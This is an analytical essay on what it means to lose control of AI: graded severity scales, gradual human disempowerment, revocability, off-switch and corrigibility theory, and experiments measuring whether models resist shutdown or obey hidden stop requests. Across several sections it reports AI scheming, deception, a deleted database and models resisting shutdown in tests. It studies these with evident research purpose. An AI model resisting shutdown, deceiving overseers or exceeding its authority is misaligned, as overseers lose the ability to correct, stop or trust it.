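They propose seven indicators for AI. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that nobody intended while appearing to cooperate. Deception means giving people false beliefs, and manipulation means finding and exploiting people who are easy to influence. Self-preservation means trying to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement. Unauthorised resource acquisition means gaining access to passwords, networks or data without permission. Goal misgeneralisation means learning a different goal from the intended one, as with the agent that learned to go to the coin's usual place instead of to the coin. Drift means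 a gradual decline in good behaviour after release.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call their scale five levels, but it also has a baseline, Level 0.

| Level | Signs |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | no indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
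| 3, high | consistent patterns across different uses, two or more indicators together, or signs that grow more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4, severe | widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | control mechanisms fail, corrections don't work and harm occurs on a large scale |

The scheme also has a threshold for reversibility. Above it, people can restore a system to a safe state only by destructive measures.

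The deleted database rates differently on the two scales. On Apollo's scale it is a deviation, and even a hypothetical $1 million loss to the company would give it a score of about 41. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues link the incident to three indicators, namely deception, self-preservation and scheming. It was an isolated incident in real use, which puts it at Level 2. But it also showed three of the four main signs of Level 4: a combination of indicators, concealment and measurable harm. The level definitions don't specify whether all four signs must be present, so one careful official could rate the incident yellow and another red.

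That looks like a fault in the drafting more than in the idea. The levels seem meant to describe the general state of AI, but some of the signs describe single cases. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on which level the world has reached.

### Early warning and proportionate response

The case for a graded definition is that the best time to act is while the signs of losing control are still small, and people need terms to describe those signs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think AI systems are more likely to gain influence gradually than to "go rogue" overnight. By Level 4, companies may already have installed the systems everywhere, and the systems may act too fast for anyone to respond between the first alarm and the damage. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

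Grades also help people respond in proportion. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues point to the UK's terrorism threat levels, which help security staff decide how much protection to put in place. A water company could use similar levels for its AI agents. After a few worrying laboratory results, it might only ask its supplier some questions. After an isolated incident elsewhere, it might stop its agents from changing pump settings without a person's approval, and after a run of serious incidents, it might go back to working the pumps by hand. In 2025 Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and graded levels are one way to set them.

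People can also learn from small failures. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, notes that people in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity learned to manage dangerous systems through incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layers of safeguards, though she doubts that these practices will be enough for more capable AI agents. According to the panel's brief, no single organisation or country sees enough AI incidents to spot every pattern. They would have to pool their reports, which is easier if a Level 2 incident means the same thing everywhere.

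A graded definition may also fit the way people actually lose control. In Boston 25 News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, Robin Geiss, head of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, says of military AI that it is "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control". Armies are adding AI to early warning, reconnaissance and much else, and no single addition has to be the decisive one. A graded definition doesn't require anyone to find the exact point. An army still has to decide when to stop adding AI, though, and a scale can only inform that decision.

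All of this depends on small failures giving some warning of large ones. Stix and colleagues suggest that some deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine", but they leave the question of which ones to future research. If the worst failures come without smaller ones first, a low level could falsely reassure people.

### What the dollars leave out

Apollo's scale measures harm, but losing control means losing an ability. The self-copying program that nobody can wipe out would score about 14 on both axes if its only harm were wasting $100 worth of electricity. That score would make it a deviation, the grade for events that are supposed to be easy to contain. If it did no damage at all, it would have no score, because zero has no logarithm. A trading agent that lost $50 billion in ten minutes before a clerk switched it off would score about 73, well inside bounded loss, the grade for events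 that are difficult to contain.

The persistence axis should catch both errors, but it can't, because Stix and colleagues use the same dollar figure for persistence as for severity. Every scenario therefore has two identical scores and lies on a diagonal line. The chart can't show whether severe events tend to be persistent, because the method assumes that they are.

Stix and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They use cost as a stand-in for persistence because the scenarios contain very little detail about how hard the harm would be to interrupt. They argue that the two are close to equivalent for the 12 scenarios they plotted, based on evidence that longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions cost more. That is plausible for a disaster that does damage every day until somebody ends it. It doesn't help when a system is unstoppable but mild, or devastating but easy to switch off, and these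 are the cases on which the binary and graded views disagree most. Stix and colleagues list such cases as a topic for future research.

Cost is a crude measure of severity too. The $543.5 trillion for extinction is the average of the world's total wealth, about $487 trillion, and a $600 trillion estimate by the American judge Richard Posner, who valued a human life at $50,000. Stix and colleagues use the same value per life for the lethal virus. If they applied it to smaller disasters, an AI system that killed 20,000 people and did no other damage would cost $1 billion. That is below the threshold, so those deaths would be a deviation, a grade meant for "some harm or inconvenience". Presumably nobody at Apollo would accept that result. Stix and colleagues suggest that other researchers could measure severity by health or wellbeing instead, which would avoid this problem.

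Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain, and ask in an appendix how anyone might quantify it when people survive. Yet two of their four extinction scenarios, from the philosophers Leonard Dung and Joseph Carlsmith, began as arguments about disempowerment. Dung's argument covers any condition in which humanity can permanently no longer determine its own future, and he thinks extinction is the likeliest form of it. Stix and colleagues plotted extinction because they could quantify it. Their chart therefore omits a world in which people live comfortably but can never again overrule the machines, which most people would rank high among the ways to lose control.

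Stix and colleagues offer the boundaries as aids to intuition and don't claim they are exact. They also warn that extinction may be over-represented because it is so easy to price. With those caveats, the scale is a reasonable way to rank disasters, but it also needs a measure of what people can still do.

Under the standard proposed in the Eurasia Review piece, control has failed for an operation if accountable people cannot prevent, interrupt or contain a consequential action outside an AI system's authorised scope "within the time the mission requires". This applies whatever the harm and whether or not the system was resisting them. In the piece's example, an officer suspends an AI system's authority to redirect military shipments. The screen confirms the order, but a second agent keeps issuing changes through another service until it is too late to cancel them. Under the standard, control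 has failed even if every shipment arrives safely.

This standard can also be graded. The piece distinguishes a wrong recommendation, an unauthorised action, a failed intervention and a system that nobody can bring back under control. These grades range from trivial to permanent and are defined without reference to money. A chart that combined them with Apollo's severity axis could place the unstoppable but harmless program and the trading agent at opposite corners, both off the diagonal that Stix and colleagues use.

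### False alarms

A definition broad enough to give early warning may also produce many false alarms. Suppose a company's AI agents carry out a million tasks a day and go against an instruction in one of every 1,000. On a literal reading of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the company loses control 1,000 times a day. Officials could not investigate all of those cases. Stix and colleagues argue that confusion over the term could make officials sceptical of the whole subject and make real warning signs harder to pick out.

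Lists of indicators can have the same fault. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite an analysis that found security flaws in about 12% of more than 7,700 files of AI-generated code. They count this as goal misgeneralisation, arguing that the models had learned to complete code but not to make it secure. That may be right, but human programmers also write insecure code. If every batch of flawed code counts as a sign that people are losing control of AI, the sign will always be present and people will learn nothing new from it.

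Stix and colleagues deal with the problem by keeping the lowest grade but not calling it loss of control, which would reduce the number of alarms. But their evidence that researchers already use the phrase this way is thin. They chose works about the implications of future AI progress and kept only the scenarios whose outcomes they could price. People usually write detailed scenarios to warn of disasters, and hardly anyone would write one about an event as small as an unwanted purchase. The absence of small events among 12 such scenarios therefore does little to show that a small event can't be a loss of control. Two of the four definitions that Stix and colleagues used to pick the scenarios, the Code's and the bill's, cover small events if read literally.

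The threshold also doesn't measure control. If one AI incident cost $1.3 billion and another cost $1.5 billion, the first would be a deviation and the second a loss of control, even if people had stopped both equally fast and in the same way. If Stix and colleagues had started from the $100 million that the US government used for attacks on physical infrastructure, the threshold would have been about 55 instead of 62, after the same adjustment for inflation.

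Tkeshelashvili and colleagues are more willing to risk false alarms. They argue that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority. This is a good reason to keep watch, but officials can't use it to decide how to respond to a particular incident.

A better defence of grades is that people don't need the same standard of evidence at every level. Pausing one agent for an hour costs very little, so a company can reasonably do it on weak evidence, even if it is wrong nine times out of ten. Taking AI out of a national power grid could cost billions, so a government needs to be much surer. Under a single definition, officials have to use one standard for both decisions, and it will be too loose for the grid or too strict for the agent. Grades let them accept many false alarms at the bottom of the scale and very few at the top, as long as the response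 at the bottom stays cheap enough that people keep using it.

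## The view that human influence can erode without any AI breaking free

Some researchers think people could end up with little say over their own future even if every AI system obeyed whoever ran it. This kind of loss of control differs from nearly all the incidents described so far, in which an AI system did something its operator did not want, such as deleting a database or escaping from a sandbox.

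Human influence could erode through passive loss of control, in which people delegate so much to AI systems that they can no longer intervene effectively. Active loss of control occurs when AI systems act to evade or oppose human oversight. *Gradual disempowerment*, from the career advice group 80,000 Hours, warns that AI could disempower people, or lead to their extinction, even if developers stop AI systems from scheming and seeking power.

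*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how human influence might erode. Companies automate work to become more efficient, and their operations speed up until only more AI can keep pace. Meanwhile, people lose the skills they would need to take over again. Armies also face pressure to automate, because a modern force without AI would be outmatched by one with it.

### Why institutions serve people

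*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the mechanism. It starts by observing that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, though nothing guarantees that they will. People influence these institutions deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. People also have influence because the institutions depend on human labour and thought, which gives them a reason to keep people alive, educated and reasonably content. This second influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

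A government needs taxpayers, soldiers, police officers and clerks. If enough of them stop work, or refuse to fire on a crowd, it has to change course or fall. Suppose that AI systems do most of the work in both the economy and the government. The government's revenue then comes from companies that own AI, and machines carry out its orders. Citizens still have all their rights, including the right to vote and protest, but the government loses much less by ignoring them.

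Companies pay wages because they need workers, and they decide what to make based on what those workers buy. As AI takes over jobs and business decisions, people account for a smaller share of income and spending, and companies have less reason to make what people want. Culture has also depended on people to create stories and beliefs and pass them on. AI systems can produce and spread these in huge quantities, and can learn which ones exploit human weaknesses.

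Competition drives this erosion. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that a clerk might lose work to another clerk with an AI assistant before losing it to an AI system working alone. At each stage, an employer that refuses to delegate to AI is slower and more expensive than its rivals. Even if each AI system does exactly the job its operator gave it, the economy or the state as a whole may drift away from what people want.

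Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of influence in one domain to make it harder to recover influence in the others. For example, people might try to elect a government that taxes AI companies heavily, but wealthy companies can pay for lobbying, and AI-generated media can shape what voters believe. A government that gets most of its revenue from those companies may also hesitate to confront them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people would lose any meaningful ability to command resources or affect outcomes, and that this loss would be effectively irreversible. In the worst case, people could not secure what they need to survive.

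The weakest step in the argument is the inference that institutions will serve people less if they need them less. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) supports this step with the example of rentier states, which get their income from resources such as oil instead of their citizens' work. It cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on their citizens while giving them little political power. Norway was already a democracy when it became rich from oil, and it remained one.

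These cases suggest that a state can keep looking after people whose labour it hardly needs, especially if it had strong institutions beforehand. They also support the paper's advice to start taxing AI use before governments lose the incentive to do so. But even an oil state needs some people to staff its army and its offices, so none of these cases shows what would happen if a state needed almost nobody.

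### Getting what people measure

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a similar decline six years earlier in *What failure looks like* (2019), which starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Police can measure reported crimes more easily than actual crime, and investors can measure wealth on paper more easily than real control over resources. Machine learning tries many strategies and keeps those that score well, so it will make people much better at reaching the goals that are easy to measure than the others.

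A police force that uses AI to reduce complaints might eventually do so by hiding its failures and giving people a false sense of security. For a while, people would notice such problems and choose better measures. But as the systems grew more complex, people would find the measures too hard to choose, and choosing them would take more trial and error by machines. Christiano, who calls this scenario "going out with a whimper", doubts that everyone would agree at any single point that things had gone wrong, since people would be getting richer for a time and the changes would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying.

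His account assumes that developers have failed at intent alignment, which means getting an AI system to try to do what its operator wants. The systems he describes are therefore not fully obedient. But an official who asks a system for fewer complaints and gets them may well believe that it has obeyed. It can be hard to tell a system that follows its instructions from one that only satisfies the measure its operator chose.

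Christiano also describes a more violent ending, an active loss of control in which AI systems that seek influence turn on people during a crisis. In a bloodless variant, military leaders issue an order and nothing happens. One reader complained in the comments that the essay leaves people thinking its scenarios involve no robot armies, when badly aligned systems could well end up controlling military force. The complaint is fair, and it shows that passive loss of control could lead to active loss. Kulveit and colleagues assume less, because their mechanism could work even if no AI system ever sought influence for itself.

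### What people would lose

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. The decisive route is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources. On the accumulative route, many smaller harms weaken society until an event triggers an irreversible collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response.

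Kasirzadeh's scenario differs from gradual disempowerment because criminals and governments cause much of the damage by misusing AI, and because it ends in collapse, whereas the world that Kulveit and colleagues fear might keep running smoothly. But in both accounts, regulators who checked AI systems one at a time could approve every one and miss the danger. Kasirzadeh proposes that bodies overseeing different sectors share data on how harms combine, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system.

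"Disempowerment" also has several meanings, and *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) separates three. Domination means that someone has illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach's power over the players is not domination, because they have agreed to it and it is for their benefit. Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, which includes getting food and shelter and forming friendships. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

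Bales mainly considers takeovers, in which AI systems seize power. He concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI to become extremely powerful, which is speculative. But he also mentions that many systems with narrow goals might together disenfranchise humanity without any of them aiming to.

Gradual disempowerment mainly involves disenfranchisement. People could live in comfort, with homes, friends and plenty of food, and still have no influence over what happened next. Incapacitation might follow if institutions later stopped providing for them. Domination would require someone to hold the power, and if every AI system obeyed its operator, that would probably be a small group of people.

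### When delegation becomes loss

People can delegate a decision without losing control of it. Many parliaments let a central bank set interest rates, but they can change the bank's mandate or replace its governors. *Who's in Charge?* likewise treats deferring to an AI assistant as harmful only if it leaves the user with, for example, a distorted picture of reality or values that are not really their own.

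One possible test of human control is revocability. People still control a decision they have delegated if they could take it back, could tolerate the consequences of doing so, and would find out when they needed to take it back.

A hypothetical ministry decides two million benefit claims a year. It once employed 5,000 caseworkers, who each decided 400 claims a year. Ten years after it brought in an AI system, 300 caseworkers remain, and they mostly handle appeals, even though the system has never disobeyed an instruction.

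The minister has the legal right to switch the system off, but the remaining staff could decide only 120,000 claims a year, or 6% of the total. If it took 18 months to hire and train the other 4,700, about 2.8 million claims would pile up, and many of the people waiting would be unable to pay their rent, which no minister could accept. If the ministry could keep using the system while it trained new staff, the main cost would be their pay of $282 million a year, at $60,000 each, which a rich country could afford. So the ministry can take the decision back slowly but not quickly, which is a much bigger problem if the system turns out to be dangerous than if ministers merely dislike how it works.

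The ministry might also never discover that it should act. Suppose officials told the system to reduce fraud and complaints. It adds more checks, and thousands of people who are entitled to benefits give up halfway through the form. The minister sees every figure improve, because the checks reduce fraud and people who give up rarely complain.

The ministry could pass this part of the test at little cost. Five experienced caseworkers could decide 2,000 randomly chosen claims a year by hand and compare their answers with the system's. If the share of claims the system wrongly refused rose from 2% to 4%, they would expect to find about 80 mistakes instead of 40, too large a difference to put down to chance. They would miss people who never finished the form, so the ministry would also need to survey them. It would have to keep training caseworkers as well, because otherwise, after another ten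 years, there might be nobody left who could tell a wrong decision from a right one.

As it stands, though, the test is too strict. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares future dependence on AI to dependence on power grids, which no country can shut off without immense harm. Yet few people would say humanity has lost control to its power grids. Engineers can repair them, and governments can decide who runs them and what they charge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws the necessary distinction by noting that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change "objectives, rules, and authority".

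People must therefore be able to regain influence over what a system does, even if they could never do without it. If parliament raises a benefit in March and claimants receive the higher amount in April, the ministry depends on its AI system but is still in control. If ministers can no longer tell whether the system has applied the new rule, or cannot get anyone to correct it, they have lost control of benefits even though the payments arrive on time. Many cases fall between these two, so revocability fits a graded definition better than a binary one.

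### Giving up control and losing it

In November 2026, AI executives argued publicly about whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* cites an Axios report that some Anthropic employees think people will and should safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, rejects a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says that losing "all agency and control and voice" in exchange for a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch".

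Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will to AI. In the post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he argues that the case against autocracy applies "word for word" to government by AI. He also distinguishes AI "running the world" from AI doing specific tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. That distinction may explain why he said in February that people would want to turn some "life-critical, safety-critical" cases over to AI. His 2024 prediction that AI systems "will be the leaders" is harder to reconcile with the post, though he could predict that without wanting it.

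The executives were arguing about giving up control, which somebody has to decide to do. People can also lose control without anyone deciding to give it up, as a king does when his ministers quietly stop carrying out his orders. The difference matters for consent and blame, but less for whether there is a way back, because people could freely choose a handover and still be unable to reverse it. The 2026 definition in the *International AI Safety Report* depends on whether anyone has control and how hard it would be to regain, so an irrevocable handover could meet it even if people made it willingly. Future generations would also have to live with the handover without having agreed to it.

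Gradual disempowerment could happen one task at a time, without anyone deciding to hand over society, even if Wang, Altman and Amodei all kept their word. Deciding benefit claims, drafting a budget and choosing which complaints a minister reads are all specific tasks. If AI systems did enough of these tasks, and nobody could check or change how they did them, Amodei's distinction between handing over specific tasks and handing over society would no longer offer much protection.

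*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Wang co-wrote, describes people becoming "passengers in an autonomous economy", so he presumably knows that a society can reach that point without choosing to. Amodei complained, with some justification, that certain AI executives say AI should be just a tool but don't change their products accordingly. But according to The Straits Times, Anthropic itself reported that its AI system, Claude, wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. The company can presumably still return that work to its engineers if they can understand the code and it is willing to fall behind its rivals.

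### Owners, voters and resistance

Critics can reasonably ask who has lost control if every AI system obeys its operator, since somebody is still giving the orders. Shareholders own the AI companies, and voters can elect governments that regulate them. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owning capital would be enough to preserve people's power. Property is worth little without courts and police to protect it, and owners may not understand what the systems managing their money are doing. Christiano imagines investors surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into believing they are having an effect.

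But advisers who manipulate an investor are not obeying. A truly obedient AI system would tell its owner the truth and could help the owner look for signs of lost influence. If AI systems are truly obedient, the argument has to rely on competition, in which an owner who insists on understanding and approving every decision loses business to owners who don't. That is a serious problem for a single company but less serious for a large country, which can impose the same rules on every company in its market, though it would still face rivals abroad. So the view holds only if AI systems are less obedient than they appear or governments fail to restrain competition. Both seem quite possible, though not certain.

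Jedlička (2026) criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh more broadly in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that in their accounts feedback only ever makes things worse and society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so events may branch or reverse. He draws on Roland's history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. He adds that people may even cause a crisis before the most advanced AI arrives, because they expect it.

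The November dispute gives Jedlička some support. Rival companies privately worried that talk of ceding control would provoke a political backlash, according to Yeni Şafak, and Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, insisted that authority belongs to humans. Jedlička is right that a forecast without resistance is unrealistic. But a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, and the mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment* would remove that leverage. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, when the harm is still small and harder to prove.

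Another objection is that societies have always depended on systems nobody commands. No one is in charge of a language or a large city's whole food supply. This is true, but those systems have always worked through people, who could change how they spoke, refuse to buy something or stop work. The main dispute is whether that participation kept such systems tolerable, and history can't settle it because people have always participated.

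People can lose influence over events without ever having had complete control. Chin and colleagues cite a 2021 argument by Lee that people never had control and so cannot lose it. That is correct if control means commanding the whole course of events, and it is a good reason not to describe the past as an age of human mastery. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* instead represents human influence as a number from 0, for no meaningful influence, to 1, for strong influence. Nobody can measure it precisely, but a fall from 0.4 to 0.05 would be an enormous loss even if the number had never been near 1. A single number also doesn't show whose influence it represents, so it might barely change while influence passed from most people to the few who own the machines.

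## Losing the ability to shut down or correct an AI system

Thorstad (2026) writes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a natural objection to fears of an AI catastrophe is that people can switch off an AI system if it misbehaves. On the binary view, this objection would be nearly decisive, because somebody would still be in control.

The objection holds only if the switch works and people are willing to use it. A system might resist shutdown, or copies of it might be running where nobody has the authority to stop them. The switch might also work, but the people holding it could be unable to accept the consequences of using it. Even people who can stop a system may be unable to correct it, so they would have to choose between a faulty system and none.

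### The off-switch game

In a 1951 radio address, Alan Turing imagined people keeping machines in a subservient position by "turning off the power at strategic moments". A machine could prevent this without having any survival instinct. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so preventing shutdown helps it complete the task.

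*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a machine would have a reason not to disable its off switch. In the game, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know how good it would be for the person it serves. The robot can act at once, without giving her a chance to intervene, or it can switch itself off. It can also propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. A switched-off robot is worth zero to her, and the robot's only aim is to get her as much value as possible.

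Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth, on average:

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7

If the person always judges correctly, she allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so the possible loss of 20 becomes 0. Deferring to her is then worth:

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

So the robot does better by leaving the switch alone, even though it is 90% sure the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds in general. A perfect judge blocks only harmful actions, so the robot never does worse by deferring to her, and it expects to do better whenever it thinks the action could turn out either well or badly.

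Real people make mistakes. Suppose the person is wrong one time in five, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is now worth:

0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 = 7.2 − 0.4 = 6.8

That is less than 7, so the robot would serve her better by ignoring her. If her error rate is e, deferring is worth 9 − 11e, which falls to 7 when e is 2/11, or about 18%. Ignoring the human is sometimes clearly right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

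Their own model of human error gives the robot more reason to defer, because the human errs mostly when little is at stake. If she blocks the good action one time in five, their formula implies that she allows the bad action, which is much more serious, only about one time in 17. Deferring is then worth about 7.08, just enough for the robot to wait for her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and mistakes, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

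The robot also has less reason to defer when it is more confident that acting is safe. If it puts the chance of harm at 1% instead of 10%, acting at once is worth 9.7 and deferring to a perfect judge is worth 9.9, so it would ignore anyone who is wrong more than about 2% of the time.

This is a problem if the robot is overconfident. Suppose it puts the chance of harm at 10% when the chance is really 30%. It would calculate that acting at once is worth 7 and that deferring to the person who errs one time in five is worth 6.8, so it would ignore her. At the true chance of harm, acting at once is worth only 1 and deferring to her is worth 4.4. The robot may therefore disregard the switch in the cases where people most need it. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is not much use.

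### Corrigibility

The off-switch game assumes that the robot is trying to get the person what she actually wants. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) had already explained why, without that assumption, uncertainty might not be enough to make a system accept shutdown. Suppose programmers tell a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction. The system might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would study people to find out. But it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging them, because it has no doubts about the goal.

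Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. Such a system lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, preferably helps them do so, and does not deceive or manipulate them. It repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault, and any new systems it builds are also corrigible.

They tried to specify the simplest part of this, a shutdown button. Suppose a system gets one score for doing its ordinary work and another for shutting down after someone presses the button. A shutdown score that is too low gives the system a reason to keep people from pressing the button, and one that is too high gives it a reason to make them press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. The obvious solution is to make the two scores equal by giving the system, after a shutdown, the score it could have expected if nobody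 had pressed the button.

This solution, called utility indifference, has a serious gap. For example, a system writing software for heavy machinery on a building site would expect the same score whether or not anyone presses the button, so it would make no effort to ensure that the machinery obeys a stop command.

Utility indifference can also produce strange behaviour. Suppose a system scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Its expected score is 5 if it just watches. It could instead build a small arm that presses its own shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, when the score is 10. Utility indifference gives the system that same expected score after a shutdown, so building the arm appears to double its score. In a more powerful system, the same incentive could lead it to do damage after every bad outcome to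 provoke people into pressing the button.

Three theorems in Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) show that the difficulty extends well beyond this one design. They apply to agents whose preferences meet certain conditions, most of which look harmless. If such an agent has a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed, it will try to prevent or cause the press accordingly, and a useful agent will usually have a preference. In Thornley's example, an agent discovers zero to five facts in either a short run or a long one. If it always prefers more facts when runs are the same length, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one.

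The last theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to avoid shutdown. For example, if an agent would give up 50 facts now to discover 101 at the next step, it would also give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. A very impatient agent would give up less to avoid shutdown, but it would be bad at long tasks.

Developers could train an agent to dislike tampering with its shutdown button. Thornley objects that an agent could stop people from pressing the button in many ways, including persuasion and threats, and might learn to avoid only the ones that came up in training. Its dislike might also be too weak to stop it from taking an unusually good opportunity to tamper.

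Thornley later proposed building agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent pursues its goals in whatever time it has, but has no preference about how long that is. Thorstad describes a 2026 experiment in which agents trained this way collected coins in small grid worlds and performed almost perfectly. But they were as likely to choose a short game as a long one, even when they could collect far more coins in the long one. Thorstad points out that there is no limit to how much value an agent could lose this way. The loss may still be tolerable if operators, rather than the agent, decide how long it runs.

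*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) connects this work to the off-switch game by treating shutdown as a special case of a game in which a machine assists a person. One of its requirements is that blocking a shutdown instruction is always worse for the machine than some other choice.

Thorstad doubts that any of this shows a catastrophe is likely. His dog would like to eat something disgusting on a walk, but drops it when asked because the request changes what it prefers. An AI agent's preferences could change in the same way, both because it cares about people's wishes and because an urgent request to stop is evidence that something is wrong. Thorstad's dog sometimes disobeys him without being a danger to him, and he thinks Thornley's argument leads to catastrophe only if agents are badly confused about what people want or hardly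 care.

Another critique, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), addresses a set of theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues that seem to show that most agents would avoid shutdown. It argues, among other things, that a result about most possible sets of values reveals little about how a particular agent will behave.

These are good objections to treating the theorems as forecasts, but Thornley's main claim is more modest. To be sure that an agent won't tamper with its shutdown button, developers must be sure that it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions, and Thornley found no condition that was clearly both feasible to violate and useful for preventing tampering. Agents may well turn out to be obedient even if no one can prove it beforehand.

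### Telling AI systems to stop

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether existing models would let people shut them down. It gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a warning that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Palisade counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still managed to answer later problems.

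According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When instructed to comply with shutdown requests, GPT-5 resisted 0% of the time, o3 2% and Grok 4 72%. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when it was also told to comply even if this interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

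Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that the models' behaviour mostly reflected confusion about which instruction took priority. DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even looking around before complying. The model complied in only 7% of 1,000 runs. That rose to 84% when it was told in advance that a shutdown message might come and that it should obey. It complied every time when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths and explained how to allow it.

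The team then told Gemini that people would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. If Gemini had a survival drive, this should have reduced compliance, but compliance stayed at 100%. o3 and o4-mini also complied when given the same instructions. All three models complied every time when the shutdown request came after they had finished the maths.

Some of the resistance may also not have been a real attempt to avoid shutdown. In a third of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply at first, it wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. Among the failures that came despite the advance warning, the share was 89%.

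One commenter replied that the results fit the old theory quite well. In this view, the models inferred that a shutdown would stop them from finishing, but gave more weight to a clear instruction when they had one. A supporter of the ambiguity explanation answered that this shows only that a model may avoid shutdown to finish its current task, not that training has given it a general tendency to preserve itself.

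The two explanations are closer than they seem, because neither requires the model to fear death. Russell's coffee robot has no such fear either, and resists being switched off only because it could not then fetch the coffee. Control depends on whether clear instructions will keep working in situations nobody has thought of, which can't be learned from a maths test. Thorstad adds that nothing harmful was at stake in Palisade's test, and that most of the thirteen models showed little sign of a problem.

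Thornley helped to design a broader test, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), that deals with some of these difficulties. The researchers took recordings of agents and developers doing software work, inserted a request to stop at various points, and observed what a model did next, in 63,000 tests across seven models. They also gave the models a way to verify that a request came from the operator, since an agent that obeys every stop request is easy to sabotage.

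The models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on one set of tasks, 1.4% on another and 3.6% on the third, Terminal-Bench 2, whose results are shown in the table. The final column shows how often each model wrongly stopped because of a request hidden in a file or query result, when the model had no way to verify the request.

| Model | Failed to stop, could verify | Failed to stop, could not verify | Wrongly obeyed a hidden request |
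|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

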